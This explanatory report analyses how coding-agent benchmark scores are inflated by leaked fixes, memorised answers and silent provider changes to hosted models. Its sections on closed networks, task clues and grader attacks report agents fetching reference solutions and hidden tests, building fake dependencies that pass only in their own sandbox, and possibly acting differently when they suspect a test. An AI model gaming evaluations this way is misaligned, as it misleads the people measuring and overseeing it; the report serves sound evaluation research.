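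Some of those passes may have come from memory. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), every model tested could recall patch or test content for more than 18% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without seeing the repository. The agent may also have found some fixes through the permitted package registries. Jain calls the proxy a best-effort control and reports no audit of the strict runs, so some of the 73.0 points could still come from retrieved fixes.

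Dan and colleagues followed individual tasks instead of inferring the overlap from totals. A frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or 68%, which is close to the estimate for Opus 4.8 Max. The loss of 114 overstates the effect of the block, because agents don't solve exactly the same tasks each time and the model would probably have failed some of the 114 on any second attempt.

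### Other comparisons of open and closed conditions

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, changed only the repository history. They ran SWE-bench Pro without internet access, first with the public images and then with images from which they had removed the later commits. The working files were identical. These are some of their results, in percent:

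| Model | Public image | Later commits removed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75 | 43.39 | 14.36 |
| Opus 4.6 | 57.45 | 50.58 | 6.87 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67 | 50.01 | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90 | 56.58 | 3.32 |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.58 | 53.70 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00 | 54.50 | −0.50 |

Most of the other models' scores barely changed, but the leak did reverse a ranking. Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 2.9 points with the later commits present and lost to it by 3.1 points without them.

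Gupta and colleagues also counted solved runs in which the agent had opened the exact commit containing the fix. For Opus 4.6, this happened on 4.67% of all tasks, less than the 6.87 points by which its score fell. The count leaves out runs in which the agent found the fix in a neighbouring commit or a later release, so it is a lower bound on the leak.

The paper attributes 18.1 points of Qwen3-Coder Next's original score to the leak, but removing the commits lowered the score by 14.4 points. By the same reasoning as for Opus 4.8 Max, the Qwen model could pass only about a fifth of the tasks it had solved by look-up once the answers were gone. The number of look-ups is therefore a poor guide to how far a score will fall, because a stronger model can often pass the same tasks without them.

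Opus 4.6 lost almost 7 points here when only the history changed, but less than 1 point in Cursor's experiment, even though that experiment closed both routes. The two studies used different harnesses and prompts, which probably affected how often the agent explored the history. The size of the gap therefore depends on the setup as well as the model.

Dan and colleagues describe another paired result from *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a 2026 revision of the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. The revision blocks code hosts, hides test material and refines 102 tasks with reported faults. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. If both runs covered all 731 public tasks, the net loss of 171 would be about 23 percentage points, slightly more than Composer lost. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a lopsided split.

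*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in only 4 of 445. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network.

The 25-point difference doesn't measure how much the look-ups helped, because the agents decided when to search. They may have searched more on hard tasks, or found fixes more easily for well-known bugs. Liu and Han discarded these runs and replaced the restriction in the prompt with one enforced on the network.

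Jain concludes that newer models retrieve fixes far more often than older ones, with the GPT models as a partial exception. Opus 4.8 Max found the fix online in 57% of Cursor's audited runs. Evidence from other setups is mixed. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, a later model, it contacted a code host in only 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the task's own repository.

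### What else differs between the two conditions

A closed network blocks ordinary help as well as answers, so an agent may fail because it can't read a library's manual or install a dependency. Cursor's proxy reduces this problem by allowing package registries, but it still blocks documentation sites. Part of the 14.1-point difference could therefore come from losing this help rather than from losing access to answers.

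The harness may need the network too. OpenCode, a coding agent that Liu and Han tested, has two search tools that rely on a program it downloads on first use. The tools fail without a connection, so Liu and Han installed the program beforehand. An evaluator who overlooked this would have blamed the model for the tools' failure.

Closing the network can also create new ways to cheat. In the trials by Dan and colleagues, some agents that couldn't download a dependency built a fake one outside the patch. Their solutions passed in the agents' own sandboxes but failed in a clean container. If an evaluator graded only in the agent's sandbox, the closed-network scores would also include false passes, and the gap between open and closed scores would look too small.

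**Prompts.** Jain notes that agents tried to look up answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Gupta and colleagues tested this effect directly by telling four Qwen models to consult the commit history before editing any file. With the later commits still available, this instruction raised Qwen3.6 27B's score from 51.4% to 66.8%. The model scored 49.7% with those commits removed, so access to them added about 2 points under the normal prompt and 17 under the new one. Evaluators who report the gap between scores with and without access should also publish the prompt.

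Comparing a developer's published score with somebody else's sealed run is especially risky because the rest of the harness may also differ. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit unrelated to CAISI, gave agents a fresh history, blocked five GitHub domains and used one plain terminal harness for all models. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% there, compared with a reported 53.4%.

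Sealing the repository presumably didn't make the model better at fixing bugs, so something else in the setup must have mattered more. The harness is an obvious candidate. Under the same restrictions, GPT-5.4-nano scored 37.4% in the plain harness and 52.1% in Codex. Lewis also found a large difference between harnesses when neither configuration had network access. A fair test of sealing therefore has to use the same harness, model settings and time limits with and without it.

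Some results also change when a trial is repeated under the same conditions. When Liu and Han reran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, between 6.3% and 7.6% of the outcomes changed. For a smaller Qwen model, 13% changed. They calculate that with 447 tasks and one run per condition, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. With 45 tasks, even a 13-point difference would be missed about half the time.

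By that standard, Cursor's gaps for Opus 4.8 Max and Composer on SWE-bench Pro are too large to be noise. Many of the Multilingual gaps are below 5 points, and Jain gives neither error bars nor the number of runs behind each score. Still, all 18 gaps are in the same direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance. But losing access to documentation would also push them in that direction, so the pattern doesn't prove that the agents lost only answers.

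### Varying history and network separately

Cursor blocked access to the history and the network together, so its experiment can't show how much each affected the scores. The audit found online look-ups in 57% of runs and history searches in 9%, which suggests that the network mattered more. But an agent that loses web access may search the history instead.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) includes an example of how easily an agent can find an available answer. The agent had to repair a security fault in a Go package whose full history was still in the workspace. Before editing anything, it searched the history once and found the original fix. According to the study, an agent can reach the fix through either web search or the history, and blocking only one is not enough.

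An evaluator can test this with four conditions. These invented scores show what might happen:

| | Network open | Network filtered |
|---|---|---|
| **History intact** | 80 | 78 |
| **History sealed** | 79 | 65 |

Sealing the history alone lowers the score by 1 point here, and filtering the network alone lowers it by 2. Doing both lowers it by 15, because an agent that loses one route can still find answers through the other. An evaluator who tried each measure separately would conclude that neither matters much. Cursor measured the top-left and bottom-right cells, while Gupta and colleagues, who kept the internet off, measured the right-hand column.

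The four conditions would still not show how much of a drop in score comes from losing access to the answers and how much from losing documentation. The evaluator could estimate this by adding comparable tasks from private repositories, whose fixes were never public. If filtering the network lowered the score by 14 points on the public tasks and by 3 on the private ones, about 11 points of the public drop would be due to the published answers. This assumes that both sets depend equally on outside help, which the evaluator would have to check.

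### When closing access changes the ability being measured

Engineers look things up all the time, and finding the right source quickly is part of their skill. A closed trial measures how well an agent repairs code with only what it has been given, which is useful to know but isn't the same as how well the agent would do an engineer's job.

The tasks in *BeyondSWE* (2026) require knowledge that the repository doesn't contain, so removing search would defeat their purpose. The benchmark includes a simple agent with search, SearchSWE, because commercial products combine search with their own prompts and models, which makes the effect of search hard to isolate.

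Blocking access can also remove part of the task. Bug reports often contain links or screenshots, and *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its ban on fetching web pages may hide these from the agent. The researchers judged leaked answers to be the greater risk. For agents whose settings can't fully block commands that read the commit history, they also count a successful run as a failure if the agent used either of two common history commands. This rule penalises an agent that read an old commit only to understand the code.

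The line between research and copying is sometimes unclear. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to reconstruct an image-rendering program. It found a well-known small renderer on its author's website and used it as inspiration without copying it directly. They think that relating a problem to similar solved ones is a key engineering skill, and they also want agents to be able to read the source code of a project's dependencies on GitHub.

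Giving an agent web access while it works on old bugs is also unrealistic, because it can find the published fix. An engineer working on a new Tutanota bug can search the web, but no fix exists yet. The open score therefore overstates what the agent could do on a new bug, while the closed score may understate it. New or unpublished tasks with normal web access would come closer to the real job. For older tasks, the evaluator could provide an offline copy of the relevant documentation from before the fix.

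### Clues that a bug was fixed long ago

An agent may start looking for a published fix because something in the sandbox suggests that one exists. In one Multilingual task, the agent had to repair a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool for processing data. It tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but this was newer than the fix and worked correctly. According to Jain, the agent inferred that the bug had already been fixed, which pushed it towards searching for the fix.

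Removing the newer copy would eliminate this clue and a possible source of the answer. Other clues are harder to avoid. The example commands in Jain's study run in a folder called "testbed", and Gupta and colleagues tell the agent in one of their prompts that hidden tests exist. Isolation may also add clues, since a mature project with a single commit and no access to GitHub looks unusual.

In nearly half of the look-ups that Liu and Han found (152 of 312), the agent cited the task's own issue or pull-request number, so it had identified the exact public bug. An agent can use that number to find a published fix directly. One of Cursor's agents found a copy of the benchmark online, including the hidden tests and reference solution.

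Sealing the history and filtering the network make such searches fail, but the agent can still recognise the task. It might recall the fix from training, or behave differently because it suspects a test. Jain considers the second possibility a harder, unsolved problem. Evaluators can at least use tools and libraries from the time of the bug, and leave issue numbers out of the prompt where the task doesn't need them.

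## Why isolation cannot rule out memorised answers

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, before any evaluator builds a sandbox for it. These weights stay fixed while an agent works on a task. If the weights encode the Tutanota fix, the agent can write it out even in a container with no network, a one-commit history and an empty home directory.

Each of a model's replies depends on its weights, the text that the harness has sent so far and usually some random choices. Isolation limits only what can enter that text. A model that worked out the fix and a model that had seen it in training could therefore produce the same transcript in the same sealed sandbox, so a pass in isolation does not show whether the answer was memorised.

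Even very strict trials cannot rule out memorised answers. Dan and colleagues closed the network and removed the fixes from the repository history, and Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks. That is good evidence that the model didn't need to look the answers up. But the tasks come from public projects, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that models may have memorised popular repositories and their fixes.

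### How much recall could add

Suppose a model remembers the fixes for 18% of a benchmark's tasks, about the lowest rate that *Schrödinger's Code Repository* found on SWE-bench Verified. If it always passes those and can work out 70% of the rest, its score is

0.18 + 0.82 × 0.70 = 75.4%.

About 24% of its passes then come from memory. If the remembered tasks are no harder than the others, the model would have scored 70% without memory, so memory added 5.4 points. A weaker model that can work out 30% of the tasks would gain 12.6 points from the same memories. Recall therefore helps weaker models more, and if only one of two equally able models saw the fixes, that model can score higher.

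### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) looked for knowledge that a model could not have obtained during the test. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models a project's name and the text of a bug report, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. In a second test, they removed the relevant functions from the faulty file and asked the models to write them. The researchers then counted how many five-token sequences in the models' code (tokens are roughly words and symbols) also occurred in the project's own corrected version.

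| Tasks | Correct file named, range across models | Highest overlap with the real function |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 28.7% |
| Newer tasks from the same projects | 50–68% | 18.2% |
| Tasks from seven other popular projects | At most 53% | 13.9% |

If the models were just good at guessing file names, they should do about equally well on any popular project. The gap between 76% and 53% therefore suggests that they had unusual exposure to the benchmark's tasks or its projects. File paths quoted in the bug reports don't explain the gap, because about a quarter of the reports in each set contained one, and the pattern persisted when Liang and colleagues excluded those reports.

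But the gap doesn't prove memorisation, because the outside tasks may be harder. They come from projects such as PyTorch and pandas, and a project with more files offers more wrong choices. Liang and colleagues compare the number of files and the length of the reports for their three main benchmarks, but not for these tasks.

The newer tasks are a better comparison because they come from the same projects. Models still named the right file for 50–68% of them, so much of their success probably came from knowing how the projects are organised. The overlap in the second test fell by almost half for these tasks, which looks more like memory of particular fixes. However, "newer" mostly means newer than the original SWE-bench, so the models may have trained on some of these fixes too.

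In a third test, the models received only the code before each changed passage and had to continue it. OpenAI's o3-mini matched at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% of the Verified tasks, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 31.6%. A match on a single short, predictable line would count. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates may be quite different for current ones.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

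OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of faulty tests and memorisation. It first noticed the memorisation when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework under repair, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Someone working only from the report and the old code would have been unlikely to choose that name.

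Faulty tasks like this can reveal recall by accident. Dan and colleagues repaired 119 SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose tests depended on something the instruction left out. The repairs make the benchmark fairer, but they also remove a clue that a model already knew the answer.

OpenAI then tested for recall systematically. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's description, reference solution and tests, and up to 15 turns to try different approaches. A judge model rated how much new task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model it was questioning, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

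All three models could reproduce the reference solution, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. The published examples vary in strength:

- GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact fix, which returns early if either the username or the password is missing. Anyone could derive the username condition from the hint, so the password condition is the better evidence.
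- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of the Astropy library word for word, including a comment. But the fix had deleted these lines, so they are part of the old file that an agent would find in its task folder anyway. GPT-5's question had also described the behaviour that the fix was meant to stop.
- Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the changed lines of a Django fix when it had only the task's ID.

OpenAI's audit shows that recall happens, but it does not report the share of tasks that each model could recall. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* reports evidence of recall in more than 65% of tasks for every model. That figure includes cases in which the model only named the affected file or function, which general familiarity with the project could explain. Human experts revealed each bug report piece by piece, and after each piece they checked whether the model had supplied correct details that weren't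 in the prompt.

A model questioned with no environment can't retrieve its answers from files or websites. A correct answer may still be a good guess, especially if the question contains hints. A wrong answer proves even less, because seeing the code during the real task may trigger a memory that the question did not.

Some researchers instead tell a model not to answer from memory. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested models on Stack Overflow questions about code repositories, and accuracy dropped substantially when the prompt told them to ignore internal knowledge. However, an instruction can't remove anything from the weights, and a model following it may also hold back ordinary programming knowledge. The study also found near-verbatim copies of accepted Stack Overflow answers in the models' output, which are stronger evidence of recall than the drop in accuracy.

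OpenAI also applied its audit to SWE-Bench Pro. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference solution word for word, so OpenAI recommended that benchmark instead. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The faults it lists concern prompts and tests, not memorisation.

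### Knowing a codebase and knowing the answer

An engineer who has worked on Django for years can legitimately use their knowledge of where the login code is, and so can a model that learned it in training. A useful test of legitimacy is whether the knowledge would help equally with a new bug in the same project. Knowing the layout, naming style and usual ways of testing would help, but remembering the wording of an old fix would not.

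In some cases, ordinary knowledge is harder to distinguish from a memorised answer. For someone who uses Django today, the `edit_only` parameter in Django 4.1 is ordinary knowledge, but in a task that starts from the code before that parameter existed, knowing about it is part of the answer.

How much a score should reflect familiarity with the code also depends on what the score is for. A team that wants an agent to maintain Django benefits from the agent's knowledge of Django. A company with private code does not, so the score could overstate how well the agent would perform on that code even if the model had memorised no fixes.

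### Comparing the agent's code with the original

Memorised code often keeps the wording of the original, so an evaluator can look for similarities in the finished work. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole codebases from a specification, measures this as

containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|,

where G₁₂ is the set of 12-token sequences in the agent's code and R₁₂ is the set in the original repository. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on between 24 and 30 of the 186 tasks, and 75% on between 8 and 13. Eight other models never exceeded 50%. If the specification or common coding habits had forced this much overlap, the other models' code should have shown it as well.

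Both remembered and downloaded code can produce high overlap, so this check works best on runs from a sealed sandbox. Low overlap is only weak evidence against memorisation, because a model may remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that agents' successful patches were much less similar to the reference patches than memorised patches would be, but does not treat this as proof that the models had memorised nothing.

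*SWE Atlas* also reports that, for its Opus 4.7 model, Anthropic screened three SWE-bench sets for problems that showed signs of memorisation and left the flagged ones out of its headline scores. This is better than ignoring memorisation, but the result depends on how well the screening works. It also makes the scores harder to compare with those of models tested on the full sets.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) has a model solve the same problem several times in separate sessions and measures how much the solutions differ. A memorised solution should come out much the same each time, but so should an obvious one-line fix, which limits the method to tasks with several reasonable solutions.

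### Passes that used public answers

Even when the grader is carefully separated, an attacker can get a false pass by writing published answers into its submission. This accounted for 12 of the 64 false passes that Houlamy and colleagues recorded in their attacks on SplitBench.

The attacker either recalled these answers from training or found them online, and Houlamy and colleagues do not distinguish between the two. An evaluator could test this by repeating the 12 attempts in a sandbox that can connect only to the model. Any public answer that still appeared would have to come from the model's memory or from something in the sandbox. The attacker was also told to avoid solving the task, so the 12 passes show what a model can do with public answers, not how often agents use them in ordinary trials.

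Houlamy and colleagues consider published material outside SplitBench's scope because no framework can hide what a benchmark has already made public. They conclude that a benchmark needing this protection must keep its test inputs unpublished.

### Tasks newer than the training data

A model can't have memorised a fix that was written after its developer collected the training data. New tasks therefore test for memorisation more directly than any change to the sandbox. *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, for example, uses a set of tasks from March 2026 that are newer than the models it tests.

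The evaluator has to trust the developer's account of when the training data ends, including data from later rounds. A new bug can also have an old solution, for instance if a similar project solved the same problem years earlier. And each new generation of models requires newer tasks, so scores from different years come from different tasks.

A lower score on fresh tasks could also mean that they are harder than the old ones. An evaluator can check this with a model trained before either set appeared. If that model does equally well on both sets while the newer model does much better on the old tasks, difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

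### Altered copies of known tasks

An evaluator can also change a known task so that remembered text no longer fits. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* does this to SWE-bench Verified in four ways:

- It rewords the bug report.
- It renames the project's files, functions and classes, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`.
- It reorders the definitions within each file.
- It rewrites the code near the fault in a different form that behaves the same.

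For the renamed version, a translator converts the agent's commands back to the real names before they run. After reordering or rewriting code, the researchers run the project's tests to confirm that the bug is still there and everything else still works.

With all four changes, the pass rates of the four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming caused the largest drop of any single change. The agents also took more steps, and over 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the repository.

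These drops may have occurred because the changes made the code harder to work with, so the researchers applied the same changes to the fresh tasks from March 2026. The agents again needed more effort, but their pass rates held up. This makes it less likely that the changes alone caused the drops on the older tasks.

This result still doesn't show that the models had memorised particular fixes, because renaming also removes legitimate familiarity with a project. If the fresh tasks come from less famous projects, pass rates on them would hold up because the models had less familiarity to lose. Testing the models on fresh tasks from the same twelve projects would distinguish memorised fixes from familiarity.

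Even with altered copies, models can use some of what they memorised. A model that remembers the idea of a fix, such as checking for a missing password before querying the database, can apply it even if the function has been renamed. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026), which asks questions about repositories, instead removes the documentation, on the grounds that models are most likely to have memorised that part. Models can still use whatever they remember of the code itself.

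### Hiding the name of the test

A milder change is to remove only the labels that identify the task. In his ARC-AGI-3 harness, Rodionov removed the benchmark's name and the games' real identifiers from everything the agent could read. This matters because two of the models he tested, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were released after the public games.

Removing the names takes away a cue that might trigger a memory, but the agent has to see the game to play it. Rodionov acknowledges that a model could still recognise a game from what it observes. In one of his setups, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level of the 25 public games with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Either good reasoning or prior knowledge of the games could explain this efficiency.

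Rodionov therefore claims only that the model has saturated the public set. The benchmark's creators reserve semi-private and fully private games for claims about generalisation.

### Random tokens made for the trial

A value drawn at random for a trial can't be in weights that were fixed earlier. If the value has 64 random bits, a single guess has about a 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ chance of being right, and a billion different guesses have about a 1 in 18 billion chance. An agent that returns the value must have obtained it during the trial.

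*DreamBench-SWE* uses random tokens for the details that agents have to remember from earlier sessions. Agents with no external memory passed 21 of 180 attempts. Of those passes, 18 came from two groups of tasks that these agents passed every time, so those tasks evidently could be passed without knowing or guessing the hidden detail. On the rest, they passed 3 of 162 attempts, or 1.9%.

Running the agents without access to the token is a valuable check for memorised answers. The model had the same weights in every condition, so if the weights had contained the details, the agents without external memory should have passed more often.

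Some of the benchmark's details may be easier to guess than a 64-bit token. Its contamination scanner searched for hidden markers including "arity=2" and "1-based", which a programmer might well write by chance. A published token can also end up in later training data, so an evaluator should draw new tokens for each trial.

Tokens have a more basic limit in bug-fixing tasks, which is that an agent can add one to a patch it remembers. If the Tutanota instruction required the new error to carry a random code, a pass would show that the agent had used the instruction, but the agent may still have remembered the rest of the patch.

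Random test inputs have a similar limit. SplitBench draws them from a secret seed whenever the original test used random inputs, which makes a memorised list of outputs useless. A model that remembers a correct program can still pass, because the program works on any input. To stop a model from passing by recall alone, the evaluator has to change the rule that the program must implement, which in effect means writing a new task.

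### Private repositories and hosted models

Tasks from private repositories avoid the problem of public fixes because web crawlers can't collect code that was never published. But private code may still contain copied open-source components or solve a problem the same way a public project does, and the same caution applies to public datasets that ship inside libraries. Outsiders also can't check private tasks for mistakes, which is a serious drawback because Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded two thirds of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

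Testing a hosted model on private tasks also reveals them to the provider. The harness sends the provider the instruction, the contents of every file the agent reads and the output of its commands. The provider doesn't receive the hidden tests and the reference solution if the evaluator keeps them outside the sandbox, but it still has a working solution when the agent succeeds.

Running a trial on a private task could affect the provider's next model if the provider keeps the conversations and trains on them. It doesn't affect the model under test, whose weights are already fixed. The first trial of the task with a provider's models is therefore the least likely to be contaminated by memorised answers, and the reliability of later trials depends increasingly on how the provider has handled the data.

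Before sending private tasks, an evaluator should check several points in the provider's terms:

- whether the provider may train on the requests and replies, and whether the customer has to opt out;
- how long it keeps them, and which exceptions apply, such as safety reviews or feedback that a user submits;
- whether the terms cover the exact account and product in use, including any tools that the provider runs and any cloud company that resells the model.

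A personal subscription may have different terms from a business contract. Rodionov, for example, ran his main experiments on nine ChatGPT Pro subscriptions instead of through OpenAI's API. His games were public, so little was at stake, but an evaluator with private tasks would need to know the terms for that kind of subscription. Terms also change, so it is sensible to save a dated copy with the results.

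A provider's promise not to train on the data is useful evidence, but an evaluator can't verify it from outside. The surest protection is to test only models with downloadable weights, on the evaluator's own machines. For hosted models, the evaluator can split the private tasks at random into two groups and use only one group in early trials. If a later model from the same provider does much better on that group than on the other, the earlier conversations may have entered its training data.

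## Changes made by the model's provider

A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name, and pinning the sandbox does not prevent this. An evaluator could rerun a trial a week later in a byte-for-byte identical Tutanota container, pass every preflight check, and still be testing a different model.

A provider can also change a model's behaviour without replacing the model:

| What changes | What happens to a request that uses the same name |
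|---|---|
| Weights | A retrained model, or another model altogether, answers it |
| Numerical precision | The model calculates with more coarsely rounded weights (quantization), which costs less and can make it less accurate |
| Serving software | New code for grouping requests or picking the next token alters the output |
| Hidden instructions | The provider edits the text that the model reads before the evaluator's prompt |
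| Default reasoning effort | The model reasons for longer or shorter if the request leaves this setting out |
| Routing and fallback | Some requests go to other servers, or to another model when the usual one is unavailable |

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, uses "product drift" for cases where a name comes to refer to a different model, and "version drift" for cases where the model stays the same but the provider serves it differently. Neither change is visible in the response.

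Evaluators can control only a little of this. They can set the reasoning effort in every request instead of relying on the default. If they use a gateway such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, they can choose one provider and switch off fallback to others, as *KBF* (2026) did when collecting reference outputs.

### Snapshots, aliases and notice periods

A provider may point an alias at a new version at any time, so a capability trial should use a snapshot, whose name often includes a date, as in `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. But observable behaviour can change even when the model ID is fixed, according to Anthropic's documentation, cited in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026). Zhu and Zhang also found four instances in which a provider's documentation contradicted their measurements.

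Some providers return a field called `system_fingerprint`, which is meant to identify the configuration behind a reply. Zhu and Zhang found that neither this field nor any other metadata field from the four providers they studied predicts stable behaviour. In their main experiments, every field they recorded stayed constant while byte-identical requests produced different rankings of the same candidates. An unchanged fingerprint is therefore weak evidence that the provider has changed nothing, though a new one is still a good reason to investigate.

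Providers also retire snapshots. Facchini found that their stated notice periods for changing or retiring a model range from zero to six months, and that providers can edit the documentation that sets these periods. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider had not kept to its own notice period. Of four models Facchini tested in September 2025, providers had retired two by the following September and withdrawn another from the route used for testing. The model used in a trial may therefore be unavailable to anyone who tries to repeat the trial a year later.

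The fourth model was still available under its old name. Facchini had asked it to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, it still favoured founders from elite universities, but their advantage had shrunk by about a fifth.

### Three serving faults in 2025

The most detailed public account of drift from a provider is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). It describes three overlapping faults:

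| Fault | Models and dates in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September | Requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs |
| Output corruption | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Replies occasionally contained very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in English text or obvious syntax errors in code |
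| Token selection | Haiku 3.5, from late August to 4 September; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | A compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Misrouting was much rarer on other platforms that offer Anthropic's models, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. Two evaluators who reported testing "Sonnet 4" that week could have had quite different exposure to the fault.

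A small share of requests can affect many agent runs, because each run makes many requests. If a run makes 50 and each has an independent 0.8% chance of going astray, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33%.

Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so the follow-ups to a misrouted request tended to reach the same wrong server. The fault would therefore have affected fewer runs than if the requests had been independent, but many of the replies in each affected run.

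Anthropic attributes the problems entirely to bugs and states that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Its own evaluations did not detect the bugs, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Benchmark scores may therefore not have changed much. But Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, so a real drop could have gone unnoticed.

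Evaluators learned about the faults late. On 9 September, five weeks after the routing fault began, Willison (2025) quoted a status notice that gave the dates. Willison also mentions an earlier fault that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. *Model output quality* (2025), the incident report on Anthropic's status page, shows that the company added Opus 3 to the affected models only on 12 September. An evaluator who published results in August could not have known any of this, but one who had kept the date and time of every request could later rerun the affected tasks.

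### Redirected names and unexplained shifts

In a clear case of product drift, Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January 2026. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, noticed the change from outside, and Together's public changelog confirmed it. They monitored 53 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight.

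An earlier study, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. At that rate, the chance of a suspected change during an eight-week trial is about 12%. The 2026 study implies a much higher rate, but it used different endpoints and a different definition of a change, so neither rate is a good estimate for a particular model.

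Of the 37 changes found in the 2025 study, 34 affected open-weight models and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. A company that hosts an open-weight model can quantize it or change the software that runs it, as any other provider can, even though users might expect these models to be the most stable. When the researchers asked for explanations, Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

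Hidden instructions have changed too. In three incidents in 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions. Its developer blamed rogue employees or a bad update.

The best-known study of drift, now mainly of historical interest, is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences between each model's two versions in how they handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. One objection is that part of the change was in the format of the answers, since a strict scorer can reject correct code because of the formatting around it. Another, from the developers of log-probability tracking, is that the study compared versions that were openly different, so it doesn't show drift behind a fixed name. The objection about format matters less for an agent trial, because a change in how a model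 writes its tool requests could stop the harness from carrying them out.

### Testing whether two sets of outputs match

An evaluator can look for drift by comparing a model's present outputs with earlier ones. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test with four steps:

1. Collect several replies to each of a fixed set of prompts, and store them as the reference.
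2. Later, send the same prompts with the same settings and collect a second set of the same size.
3. Calculate how far apart the two sets are.
4. Mix all the replies, split them at random into two new sets and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits whose distance is at least as large as the real one.

A low p-value means that the difference between the dates is larger than chance would normally produce. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy,

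MMD = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(n, n′)] − 2 E[k(r, n)],

where r and r′ are two reference replies to the same prompt, n and n′ are two new replies to it, and E is the average over all such pairs. The function k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose two reference replies agree at 3 positions on average, and so do two new ones. If a reference reply and a new reply also agree at 3, the distance is 3 + 3 − 6 = 0. If they agree at only 2, it is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2.

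With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected quantization and watermarking with a median power of 77.4%, so it would typically miss such a change about a quarter of the time. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit precision. Gao and colleagues then compared 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with the weights Meta published, and found that 11 of the endpoints differed. Each audit cost less than $1.

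Nobody outside the company has the weights of a closed model, so the reference has to be an earlier sample from the same service. The test can then show that the model has changed since that sample, but not that it was the right model to begin with. A pass also applies only to the prompts tested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the method on companies that resell access to models, warns against treating a pass as proof of faithful serving.

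### Cheaper tests

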